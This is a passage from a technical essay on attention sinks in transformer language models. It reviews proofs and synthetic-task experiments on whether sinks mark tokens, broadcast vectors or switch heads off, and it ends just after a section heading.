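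Finite tags also limit the choice of $b$. If $b = -20$ in the original example, the last token's tags and number combine to a multiplier of $-10 + 8.99 = -1.01$. Because this is negative, the tagged numbers get lower scores than the untagged tokens, and the model averages 0.4, −0.2 and the separator's zero, for an output of about 0.07.

Zhang and colleagues define a token as tagged if its second coordinate diverges and untagged if it stays finite. No token in a real model is tagged, because its coordinates are always finite, so a relative measure, such as the share of variance between groups, is more useful for real models.

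### Sufficient but not necessary

The theorem shows that the mechanism is sufficient for averaging, since it assumes particular parameters and shows that a model with those parameters solves the task. It doesn't support the claim by Zhang and colleagues, in the abstract of the February version, that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, or their description of it in the conclusion as "not incidental but necessary". A proof of necessity would have to start from an arbitrary model that solves the task and show that it must contain a sink and tags. Researchers have proved that softmax attention needs a sink for a different task, in which a model must respond to a trigger token.

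We can argue informally that this small model needs some kind of mark. The number 0.3 has the same starting vector before and after the separator, and the model has no position encoding, so the second layer can attend to the two copies differently only if the first layer adds something different to each. Only the separator indicates where the boundary is. But this argument doesn't require nearly all of the attention to go to the separator, and it assumes that the model has to attend differently to the numbers before and after it.

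If the separator is always in the same place, the model could use subtraction instead. In the first layer, the separator collects the sum of the numbers before it. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all six tokens. If the value matrix doubles each number and gives the separator minus twice the earlier sum, the output for the example is

$$\frac{2\,(0.4 - 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) - 2\,(0.4 - 0.2)}{6} = 0.3$$

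No number has a tag, and none attends to the separator in the first layer. The factor of 2 is $T/(T-t)$, so it has to change whenever the separator moves, which is difficult with fixed matrices and no feed-forward network. Zhang and colleagues varied the separator's position to make the task more complex, and this also rules out the simplest alternative to marking.

A model with position encodings has another alternative, even when the separator moves. Suppose that all lists have the same length and each position has its own coordinate in the residual stream. In the first layer, only the last token attends to the separator, and it copies the separator's position. The second layer then uses a matrix with one entry for each pair of positions:

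$$M_{tj} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } j > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a large $\beta$, the last token attends equally to all the numbers after the separator and ignores everything else. The numbers have no tag, and the separator isn't a sink because only one token attends to it. This solution needs a matrix of rank $T-1$, while the theorem's matrix has rank one, so training might well produce tags instead. But it shows that a transformer doesn't always need a sink or tags to average the numbers after a separator.

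The September 2025 revision makes a weaker claim. According to its abstract, *Attention Sinks* introduces a minimal problem that "can be solved through" the mechanism and in which the mechanism emerges through training. "Can be solved through" means that the mechanism is sufficient, which the February theorem proves for averaging. The mechanism could emerge through training even if other solutions exist.

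### Whether a weaker mark could work

The theorem relies on the separator receiving almost all the attention of later tokens. The next table shows how the worked example changes when the sink is weaker, still with $d = 1$ and $b = 0$.

| $s_{\text{tag}}$ | Last token's weight on separator | Tags of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.42, 1.28, 1.14 | 0.239 |
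| 5 | 0.91 | 3.79, 3.71, 3.63 | 0.261 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 5.96, 5.94, 5.92 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.00, 9.00, 8.99 | 0.298 |

At $s_{\text{tag}} = 1$, the separator looks exactly like the number zero, so there are no tags and the model averages all six tokens. At 3, the tagged numbers get 81 percent of the attention in the second layer. At 5, they get practically all of it, but the output is still wrong because they don't get equal shares. The number 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, while 0.5 gets 0.24.

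Making the second layer more sensitive doesn't solve this. With $s_{\text{tag}} = 3$, raising $d$ from 1 to 5 almost eliminates the attention to untagged tokens, but the output falls from 0.239 to 0.203, because a larger $d$ also amplifies the differences between the tags. Having equal tags matters more than having large ones, because a large $d$ could make up for even very small tags if they were all equal.

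Attention patterns other than near-total attention to the separator can also make the tags equal. In a language model, the later tokens could divide their attention evenly between the separator and a start token whose value is zero. Each later token would then get half the usual tag, and a second layer with four times the usual $d$ would produce the same scores.

A feed-forward network between the two attention layers makes an even weaker mark sufficient. Let the first layer spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens, and let only the separator have a nonzero value $u$ in the tag coordinate. The token at position $i$ then receives $u/i$ if it comes after the separator and exactly zero if it comes before. In the worked example, the last three tokens receive $u/4$, $u/5$ and $u/6$. Those marks are too uneven to use directly, but a simple network can convert them:

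$$g(m) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{T\,m}{u}\right) \ \text{ for } m \ge 0, \qquad g(m) = 0 \ \text{ for } m < 0$$

Every later number now has a tag of exactly 1. If the separator's tag coordinate starts at $-u$, it is still negative after the first layer, so the separator gets a tag of 0. The second layer can then average the tagged numbers as before. In this version the last token gives the separator a sixth of its attention, the same share it gives every other token, so the model marks the later numbers without any attention sink.

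Real transformers have feed-forward networks, so they could in principle use this solution. Its main weakness is that $u/i$ shrinks as the text gets longer. At position 10,000, the mark would be one ten-thousandth of the separator's value and could easily be lost among the other information in the residual stream. A strong sink gives every later token a mark of about the same size, which is a good reason to use sinks for marking even though they are not strictly necessary.

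If the model normalizes each token's vector before the second layer, the tag coordinates of all the tagged numbers come out close to $\sqrt{2}$, even if the original tags were somewhat uneven. With $s_{\text{tag}} = 5$, $d = 5$ and a fixed factor of 2.63 to undo the shrinking of the numbers, the output in the example is 0.296, compared with 0.261 in the table. But normalization rules out the theorem's limit, because the normalized numbers shrink to zero as the tag goes to infinity, which leaves the second layer nothing to average.

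Normalizing before the first layer would do more damage, because the separator stands out from the numbers only by its length, and normalization removes that difference. The separator's vector (0, −10) would become (0, −1.41), while the number 0.1 would become (0.14, −1.41). A normalized model would have to give the separator its own direction, which is easy in a residual stream with thousands of coordinates.

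### Whether training finds the solution

The February version describes its model as one trained to average numbers, but the theorem sets the parameters by hand. The existence of a good solution doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the worked example, strengthening the sink doesn't steadily improve the output, which rises to 0.260 at $s_{\text{tag}} = 3.75$, falls to 0.258 at 4.5, and then rises towards 0.3. A stronger sink separates the tagged numbers from the rest, but for a while it also makes the weights on the tagged numbers less equal. If training adjusted only $s_{\text{tag}}$ and used only this list, it could get stuck near 3.75. Real training would use many lists and also adjust the matrices, so it might not get stuck, but the claim about training needs an experiment to support it.

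The September revision reports that the mechanism emerges through training on its minimal problem. The abstract of *Attention Sinks* doesn't define that problem or describe the training, so it is unclear whether the problem is the averaging task. The result is plausible because Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a different task and also obtained a sink that passes a sizeable vector to other tokens.

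A model without position encodings or feed-forward networks can't use most of the alternatives above, so it would be unsurprising if tags emerged in training. It would be more informative if they also emerged in a model that could have used a table of positions, or even attention followed by a threshold. It would also matter whether they emerged in every run or only from some starting values.

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, could also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Kaul and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, which found that the widely used optimizer Adam leads to sinks and outlier features. If Adam tends to produce sinks even when the task doesn't need them, a sink in a trained averaging model could be partly a side effect of the optimizer. Training the same model with a different optimizer would help test this. Removing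 individual tags, as in the worked example, would also help, because the second layer wouldn't use the tags left by a sink that is only a side effect.

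## Synthetic tasks for switching a head off and for broadcasting

In the separator task, a sink marks the tokens that attend to it. Researchers have also built three small tasks in which a head must sometimes add nothing, and in these the sink's value vector becomes small. They built a fourth in which every token must receive the same vector, and there the sink's value vector stays as long as any other token's.

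### Copying after a trigger

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained small models on a task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each text is a start token followed by a string of characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's works. The letters t and e and the space are triggers. The character after a trigger always copies the one before it, so "a" follows "hat" and "n" follows "ane".

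The model has one attention head and one feed-forward network, and is trained to predict the next character. The head learns to copy, and the feed-forward network learns to predict what follows ordinary characters. When Guo and colleagues set the feed-forward network's output to zero, the model still copied much better than chance but predicted almost at random after ordinary characters. When they set the head's output to zero, the model copied worse than chance, but its predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before.

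Guo and colleagues describe a head that switches between an active and a dormant state within a single text. The head is active at a trigger, where it attends to the preceding character and passes on that character's value. It is dormant at ordinary characters, where its output would not be useful, and it usually attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the text.

The model learns both parts of the task within about 1,000 training steps, but the start token keeps gaining attention long afterwards, and its value keeps shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model whose feed-forward network already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters. Suppose that $N$ characters are visible besides the start token, that their scores are all zero, and that their values add up to $w$. If the start token has score $\alpha$ and value $\beta$, the head adds

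$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + w}{e^{\alpha} + N}$$

to the numbers from which the model computes the probability of each next character. Since the prediction was already perfect, any addition does harm unless it raises all 64 numbers equally.

If $\beta$ is zero, the model can reduce the harm by raising $\alpha$. With 100 visible characters, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 increases the start token's share of attention from 1 to 97 percent and shrinks the unwanted output by a factor of about 30. The benefit of raising it further gets smaller and smaller. The rate of increase is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, so after a training time $t$

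$$\alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t + \text{constant}$$

and each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the score.

A large $\alpha$ in turn changes the start token's value, because the more attention the token gets, the more damage any harmful part of its value does, and training removes that part. If $\beta$ starts out random, the analysis predicts that it shrinks to roughly $1/\sqrt{64}$, or an eighth, of its original length. What remains raises all 64 numbers equally. Guo and colleagues call this process mutual reinforcement, because a harmless value attracts attention, which makes the value still more harmless.

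The same analysis shows that the simplified model could do without a sink. Its loss is as low as possible for any $\alpha$ if

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha} w$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is any number. The start token's value then cancels the sum of the others, even if it gets no more attention than they do. Trained models nevertheless end up with a large $\alpha$. A likely reason is that the analysis treats $w$ as fixed, whereas in real texts it depends on which characters have appeared. A fixed value can't cancel a changing sum, but a large $\alpha$ suppresses the sum whatever it is.

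The start token's value doesn't always shrink to zero. In one version of the simplified model, Guo and colleagues trained $\beta$ directly along with the feed-forward network, and the value settled at a sizeable constant. It went to zero when they multiplied $\beta$ by a second trainable matrix. A constant value does no harm in this task because the feed-forward network can learn to subtract it. A dormant head may therefore add a fixed bias instead of nothing.

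The process requires softmax. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, the model learned the task within 200 steps without a sink. Three-layer softmax models trained with Adam also developed a massive activation at the start token. When the models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, the massive activation disappeared but the sink remained.

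### A head that is active on code and dormant on prose

Guo and colleagues then looked for heads in trained language models that switch between the two states. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 puts most of its attention on the start of the text when the model reads Wikipedia articles, and on other tokens when it reads code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly changed its predictions on Wikipedia. We would expect this if the head does nothing on Wikipedia articles, although other heads could also have compensated for its removal.

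They selected head 25 because it is easy to interpret. Two other heads in the same layer also switch states. Head 28 is dormant more often on code than on prose, the reverse of head 25, and head 20 shows no clear difference between the two.

Guo and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B through training, using the weights its developers published at many stages. On a short prompt about summer and winter, both the first token and the first full stop became sinks in layer 24. Their values shrank while the scores of the first token rose, as in the small model.

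A larger test on 128 Wikipedia excerpts of eight tokens each gave a more mixed result. It examined the two tokens that received the most attention in every head, and only the first token's value vector was much shorter than those of ordinary tokens. Later sinks may therefore keep sizeable value vectors, though the token with the second-most attention in such a short excerpt may be only a weak sink.

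### A task that provably needs a sink

In Bigram-Backcopy, the sink could be just a habit of training. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, constructed a task that no softmax head can solve accurately without one. Each text has a start token, one trigger at a random position $j$, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three coordinates of each token's vector show which of these types it is, and the remaining coordinates contain random numbers (zeros for the start token). The target output is

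$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. At all other tokens, it must output zero. Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads like the one in Llama 2 and a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

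The model in the theorems consists only of causal attention, with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo measures its error in the worst case, as the largest error at any position of any possible text. There are three theorems:

- **One softmax layer.** For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ low enough that every model with an error of at most $\eta$ has a sink at the start token. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every token other than the trigger gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention.
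- **Several softmax layers.** If the error is low enough and the trigger is not at position 2, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is some layer in which some ordinary token gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention.
- **ReLU attention.** A single layer can solve the task with no error at all and no attention to the start token.

The proof for one softmax layer rests on a conflict between the trigger and the other tokens. The trigger needs the content of the ordinary tokens to compute their mean, so the value matrix has to preserve it. But any other token that attends to ordinary tokens then receives this content too, when it should output zero. The argument runs as follows:

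1. The start token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value has a length of at most $\eta$.
2. Consider a text in which one ordinary token follows the start token. Its output must be within $\eta$ of zero, and the start token contributes at most $\eta$. The ordinary token's contribution to itself, meaning its weight times its value, therefore has a length of at most $2\eta$. Adding tokens to the text can only lower an existing softmax weight, so the limit also holds in longer texts. A similar comparison with two ordinary tokens shows that one contributes at most $4\eta$ to the other.
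3. Now suppose that the start token often gets less than $1-\varepsilon$ of a token's attention. Some ordinary token then often gets at least a fixed weight $\gamma$, so its value can't be longer than $4\eta/\gamma$. As the error falls towards zero, the value matrix has to shrink a whole range of ordinary tokens to almost nothing.
4. This range must contain two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content coordinate. Put each of them between the start token and the same trigger $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$.
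5. The start token, $z$ and $z'$ all have values close to zero, so in both texts the model outputs little more than a multiple of the trigger's value. These two outputs can differ noticeably only along one direction. There are at least two content coordinates, so we can choose $z$ and $z'$ to differ in one that doesn't lie along this direction. The model must then get at least one of the two means wrong, which contradicts the assumption that its error is close to zero.

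This covers tokens before the trigger. Ran-Milo then shows that tokens after the trigger give it almost no attention. Moving the trigger to the end of the text reduces this case to the one already proved.

The first step also explains why this sink is a no-op. The target output at the start token is zero, so that token's value must be close to zero before any other token attends to it.

The multi-layer theorem is much weaker because it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. The proof requires only that the token at position 2 attend strongly to the start token in one layer, which we would not normally call a sink.

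The theorem also requires extremely low errors. If position 2 never gives the start token more than $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, position 2 keeps a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ on itself in every layer, and at least $\varepsilon^D$ after $D$ layers. The proof then bounds the length of the token's final value by $2\eta/\varepsilon^D$, where $\eta$ is the error. With four layers, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an error of 0.01, this bound is 200, which is too large to rule anything out. The error would have to be several orders of magnitude smaller.

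Ran-Milo also trained models on 16-token texts until the error fell below 0.01. In a single softmax layer, every token except the trigger gave nearly all its attention to the start token, with negligible variation across 1,000 test texts. A ReLU layer reached similar accuracy with almost no attention to the start token.

In the theorem's ReLU solution, a score is one if the attending token is the trigger and the attended token is not the start token, and zero otherwise. Dividing the trigger's weights by $j-1$ makes the head output the mean. At every other position all the weights are zero, so the head outputs zero without having to attend to any token.

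The larger models in the experiments had residual connections, which the multi-layer theorem doesn't cover. Sinks appeared in all heads of a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but head 3 of layer 4 gave the start token almost no attention. The corresponding ReLU models had no sinks.

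Ran-Milo describes Zhang and colleagues' work on averaging as closely aligned with the trigger task. Both tasks involve a mean, but they use the sink in opposite ways. In the separator task, the numbers to be averaged attend to the sink and receive a long value that marks them. In the trigger task, the token that computes the mean does not attend to the sink, and the tokens that do attend to it receive nothing. The model doesn't need to mark tokens in the trigger task because the input already labels each one as start, trigger or ordinary.

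### Silencing flagged tokens

Fesser and colleagues designed one task for no-op sinks and another for broadcast sinks. The first, conditional damping, uses 32 tokens, each a vector of 64 random numbers. A fixed direction $g$ determines which tokens are flagged, and the head's target output is

$$o_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_i \cdot g > 0 \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

About half of the tokens are flagged, so a head that is always off can't solve the task. The model is a single attention head with no causal mask and no feed-forward network. It learns a vector for each position and an extra one for the first position. The loss compares the target with the head's output alone, before the model adds that output to the residual stream.

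An unflagged token can reproduce itself by attending to itself. In all the runs that Fesser and colleagues tested, training produced a sink with a value close to zero, and flagged tokens attended to it. Flagged tokens could in principle have output zero by instead spreading their attention over values that cancel.

Their Lemma 1 shows why a strong no-op sink needs a small value. Suppose that a sink $s$ takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention of every token in some group, and that the head's output for these tokens has a length of at most $\delta$. As before, write the output as $o_i = A_{is}v_s + r_i$, where the remainder $r_i$ has a length of at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. Then

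$$(1-\epsilon)\,\|v_s\| \le \|o_i - r_i\| \le \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$$

and dividing by $1-\epsilon$ gives the lemma:

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a head's output is exactly zero and the sink takes at least 80 percent of the attention, the sink's value can be at most a quarter as long as the longest value. The cancelling sink described earlier reaches this limit, with a value of −0.25 that offsets the 0.2 contributed by the other tokens. At 99 percent, the limit is about 1 percent of the longest value. A sink that takes nearly all the attention can therefore cancel very little, and the head's output can be zero only if the sink's value is close to zero.

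The lemma applies to one head at a time. Two heads in the same layer could each have a strong sink with a long value, and these values could cancel in the residual stream. A long value therefore shows that a sink affects its own head's output, but not necessarily that the layer as a whole changes the tokens.

The head must also send only the flagged tokens to the sink. Fesser and colleagues show how one direction in the query–key matrix can do this. If the matrix is $\sigma g g^\top$, with $g$ of length one, and the sink's vector has length $\ell$ along $g$, the score of token $i$ for the sink is

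$$S_{is} = \frac{\sigma\,\ell\,(x_i \cdot g)}{\sqrt d}$$

Flagged tokens get a positive score and the others a negative one. The model can sharpen the distinction with larger weights, which increase $\sigma$, or with a massive activation at the sink, which increases $\ell$. But under this scheme, a barely flagged token has a score near zero, so it can't attend strongly to the sink.

The trained model's query–key matrix had one singular value much larger than the rest, unlike that of a control model trained with almost no flagged tokens. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that sinks and low-rank attention matrices occur together. It is weaker evidence for their claim that low rank causes sinks, because the need to pick out flagged tokens could have produced both in this task.

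Sinks formed fastest when about half of the tokens were flagged, but Fesser and colleagues also saw them form, after longer training, when the share was 10 or 90 percent. The target for flagged tokens didn't have to be zero for sinks to form. If the target is half of the original vector, for example, a token can split its attention equally between itself and a sink with a value of zero.

To test whether the small value switches the head off, they trained a variant in which the loss applies to the residual stream after the head's output is added. The head must leave some tokens unchanged by adding nothing to them, and turn the others into zero by subtracting each token's own vector. The first token is the same in every input and the loss ignores it, so the head can use it as a sink.

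Tokens that had to stay unchanged gave 99.3 percent of their attention to this sink, while the others gave it 1.2 percent. The sink's value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary value. Setting the sink's value to zero left the mean squared error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.50, almost entirely because of the tokens that attend to the sink. Preventing tokens from attending to the sink raised the error to 0.14.

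The attention weights in this model would pass on a large vector if the sink had one. The head is silent for these tokens only because the sink's value is almost zero. (Swapping in the sink's value from another input had no effect, but this was inevitable because the first token never changes.)

### Broadcasting one token to all the others

The second task, global broadcast, again uses 32 random vectors of 64 numbers. The source is the token that points furthest along a fixed direction $u$, and the model must add a rotated copy of it to every token:

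$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, x_j \cdot u, \qquad y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

The rotation $R$ is the same in every input, but the source can be at any position. The model has no causal mask and has two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward network.

In Fesser and colleagues' main example run, all tokens attend to the source in layer 1. The head's output there has a stable rank of about one, as expected when every token receives nearly the same vector. The value vectors of the source and of the other tokens have similar lengths, around 5.5. In layer 2, each token mostly attends to itself, and the stable rank is higher.

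The model used for the interventions had a strong sink at the source in both layers. On average, tokens gave the source 93 percent of their attention in layer 1 and 97 percent in layer 2. The table gives the mean squared error after a change to one layer.

| Change | Error, layer 1 changed | Error, layer 2 changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Source's value set to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 |
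| Attention to the source removed | 0.59 | 2.27 |
| An ordinary token's value set to zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model needs both sinks, but these results don't show what each one passes on. A model that left every token unchanged would have an error of about 1.05. Setting the source's value to zero produces a far larger error, so zeroing it must do more than remove the shared vector. Later parts of the model probably depend on the value in other ways.

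In a more informative test, Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value with the source's value from another input, leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the value contains the information to be broadcast, every token should then receive a rotated copy of the other input's source.

This happened in layer 2, where the error relative to the new target fell from 1.91 to 0.23 and all tokens changed by almost exactly the same vector. Inserting the value of an ordinary token from the other input changed the output by a similar amount but raised this error to 2.12. What the tokens received therefore depended on the content of the source's value.

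The same swap in layer 1 lowered the error only from 1.91 to 1.87. The model depends on this sink too, but the vector it passes on is not the one that reaches the output. Fesser and colleagues don't establish what it does instead. Two sinks can therefore have different functions even when they are at the same token, attract similar amounts of attention and the model depends on both. The layer that broadcasts also varies between runs, since in the main illustration it was layer 1.

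This task tests only part of Zhang and colleagues' account. Every token receives the same vector, so the vector doesn't distinguish groups of tokens. The model is also trained to output this vector directly, so no later layer has to use it. The task shows that training can produce a sink with a long value vector that depends on the input, but not that such a sink can sort tokens into groups or that a model would learn to use the groups.

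### What each target builds in

The table compares the four tasks with the separator task. Zhang and colleagues set the separator model's parameters by hand in their theorem, while the other entries are for trained models.

| Task | Target | Tokens that attend to the sink | Sink's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | Mean of the numbers after the separator | Numbers after the separator | Long, and marks those numbers for the next layer |
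| Bigram-Backcopy | Next character | Ordinary characters | Short |
| Trigger | Mean at the trigger, zero elsewhere | All except the trigger | Close to zero |
| Conditional damping | Zero for flagged tokens, a copy of the input for others | Flagged tokens | Close to zero |
| Global broadcast | Each token plus a rotated copy of the source | All tokens | As long as other values, and varies with the input |

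The target mostly determines the last column. The trigger task and conditional damping require a zero output for certain tokens, and a strong sink can produce that only if its value is close to zero. Bigram-Backcopy doesn't specify the head's output, but it has the same effect because the feed-forward network can predict the next character without the head unless the current character is a trigger.

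A no-op sink alone can't solve the global broadcast task, because information from one token has to reach all the others. But the task doesn't require a sink, because a model with a separate pathway for shared information can solve it with little attention to the source token. In the separator task, the small model has to mark the later numbers in some way.

Unlike the synthetic tasks, language-model training doesn't dictate whether a sink acts as a no-op or a broadcast, because the loss depends only on next-token prediction and no head has its own target. The small models in these tasks mostly have one or two heads, so if a task requires a no-op or a broadcast, one of those heads has to provide it. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads and many different value matrices, so the same full stop could be a no-op sink in one head and a broadcast sink in another.

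None of the tasks tests which kind of sink a model forms when both are viable. A more revealing task would require a head to leave some tokens unchanged and mark others, with a constant start token and separators that vary with the text. If the start token reliably became a no-op sink and the separators became broadcast sinks, this would support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that first-token sinks and later sinks have different functions, though it would show only that training can produce this difference.

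These results may not apply to larger models. When Guo and colleagues removed the start token from Bigram-Backcopy, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead. In most language models, however, the first token becomes a sink even without a start token.

The broadcast sinks also differ between the small model and pretrained models. In the small model, the source's value contains information specific to the input, and swapping it changes the output accordingly. In the pretrained image models that Fesser and colleagues tested, replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from another image made much less difference than inserting an ordinary token's value. Those sinks seem to pass on largely the same vector whatever the image, which is closer to a constant bias than to the input-specific information that the synthetic task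 requires.

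## Do sinks in trained models mark tokens or switch heads off?

In the synthetic tasks, the training target largely determined whether a sink passed anything on. Language-model training does not determine this, and researchers have proposed several functions for the resulting sinks. A sink might let a head do nothing, keep tokens from mixing too much, supply a fixed vector that the model needs, or mark groups of tokens. Most of the evidence concerns the first token, which seems to pass on a small constant vector that models still rely on. The most informative experiment has not yet been done on sinks at later tokens in language models.

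### What each account claims

The simplest account is Guo and colleagues' account of dormant heads, in which a head with nothing useful to add attends to a token whose value does little harm. This would explain why sinks are usually tokens with little meaning and why many have short value vectors.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, add a reason why large models in particular would need quiet heads. Every attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the tokens can become too alike to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. Their theorem limits how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can change token $j$ after $L$ layers:

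$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

A path goes from $i$ to $j$, and in each layer it either moves to a later token or stays at the same one. Each factor $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a small constant if the path stays at the same token. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

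Suppose a model has one head per layer and each token spreads its attention evenly over 100 others, giving each a weight of 0.01. If a sink receives 90 percent of the attention instead, the other weights fall to about 0.001, and a path with three moves between ordinary tokens contributes about one-thousandth as much as before.

This argument only requires the sink to be insensitive to changes elsewhere in the text, so the sink's value can be nonzero. The first token in a causal model always meets this condition because it attends only to itself. A later sink can pass on changes from the tokens before it, although a massive activation would weaken this effect.

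Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a key bias, a fixed key that absorbs spare attention while its value contributes very little. Sun, Chen and colleagues focus more on the value. In their account, tokens with massive activations add a nearly constant vector to the attention output, as an explicit bias term would.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, propose that sinks are reference frames that anchor the space of token vectors, roughly as an origin and axes anchor a map. They distinguish centralized, distributed and bidirectional frames, and find that the type depends partly on how a model encodes position. The frames emerge in the earliest stages of training. A single reference point for all tokens would be hard to distinguish from a bias, but if different tokens used different reference points, the proposal would be close to the view that sinks mark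 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues propose marking as an explanation only for later sinks, which they argue the older explanations don't cover. A bias should be constant, but the positions of later sinks depend on the text. And a head can already switch off by attending to the first token, so additional sinks seem unnecessary for that purpose.

Neither reason is decisive. Sinks at different positions can still have nearly the same value, because massive activations hide most token-specific information. A second sink for switching heads off could also be useful if position encoding weakens attention to the first token over long distances.

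The accounts also overlap. A sink whose value vector is zero both switches a head off and limits mixing. A first-token sink with a longer value vector still limits mixing, but it also adds a bias. Only the marking account requires some tokens to receive a different vector from others.

### Evidence that sinks keep heads quiet

The clearest single case is a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues found that in an example text, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophes have the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and a small one everywhere else. This matches the no-op account, but it is only one head out of hundreds.

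They also tested over-mixing in the same model by changing one word in a text, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors of all tokens changed in each layer. When they repeated the test without the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became much smoother, with each token attending more evenly to the rest of the text.

This supports the claim that the sink limits mixing, but removing the start token takes away both the place where heads put their spare attention and any vector that the token passes on. A text without a start token is also an unusual input for Gemma, which might by itself make the model less stable. Setting the start token's value vector to zero while keeping the token in the text would separate these effects.

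The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues confirm both predictions, using the Llama 3.1 family and models they trained themselves. In Llama 3.1 405B, the start token receives almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt. But when Gu and colleagues compared five model families, only Pythia models tended to have more obvious sinks as they got larger. They used texts of 64 tokens, though, which may be too short for over-mixing to matter much. Their training runs support the prediction about length, because sinks didn't emerge when each token could attend only to a small window of recent tokens.

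Measurements of value vectors across whole models agree with the apostrophe head result. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the first token's value vector with the median in the same head, using two Llama models, two Gemma models and Mistral-7B. The typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. They summarize this as 3 to 10 times smaller, though a ratio of 0.05 would make it 20 times smaller.

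A short value vector could be a side effect of whatever makes the token a sink. Gu and colleagues tested whether training favors short values. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters besides the embeddings, and gave each head an extra key that every token could attend to. The extra key's value was learned in some models and fixed in advance in others. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the extra key or at the first token.

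| Addition to each head | Sink at extra key | Sink at first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, fixed value of length 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, fixed value of length 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |
| Learned vector added to the output, no extra key | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

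When the heads were given an extra key with a value of zero, they used it and stopped using the first token. When the extra key had a large-norm value instead, they went back to the first token, whose value they could still adjust. A learned value worked no better than a value of zero, so these models needed somewhere to put their attention, but it didn't have to add anything to the heads' output.

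The last row is evidence against the idea that a sink exists mainly to add a constant vector. When the model could add such a vector to every token directly, the first-token sinks remained. But the long values in the table pointed in a direction the researchers chose, so the heads may have attended elsewhere because that direction was useless. Gu and colleagues also studied only first-position sinks and left those at full stops and line breaks to future work.

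Oskin's test on Mistral-7B does include later sinks, because he defines sinks broadly. He took a head's attention to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. At the two layers he reports, 0 and 8, this harmed the model more than setting the head's output to zero. Evidently, a head with nothing to contribute does more harm by outputting an average of recent tokens than by outputting nothing.

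Oskin concludes that a head attending to a sink "has chosen to say nothing". His experiment doesn't establish this, because he never compares the sink's real value with a value of zero. The result would be the same if the sinks passed on a useful vector. His other figures suggest that heads are fully switched off less often than the amount of attention on sinks implies. The median head gave sinks at least 90 percent of its attention for only 3.8 percent of tokens, though for a quarter of the heads the share of tokens was above 22.6 percent.

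### Why a short value can still matter

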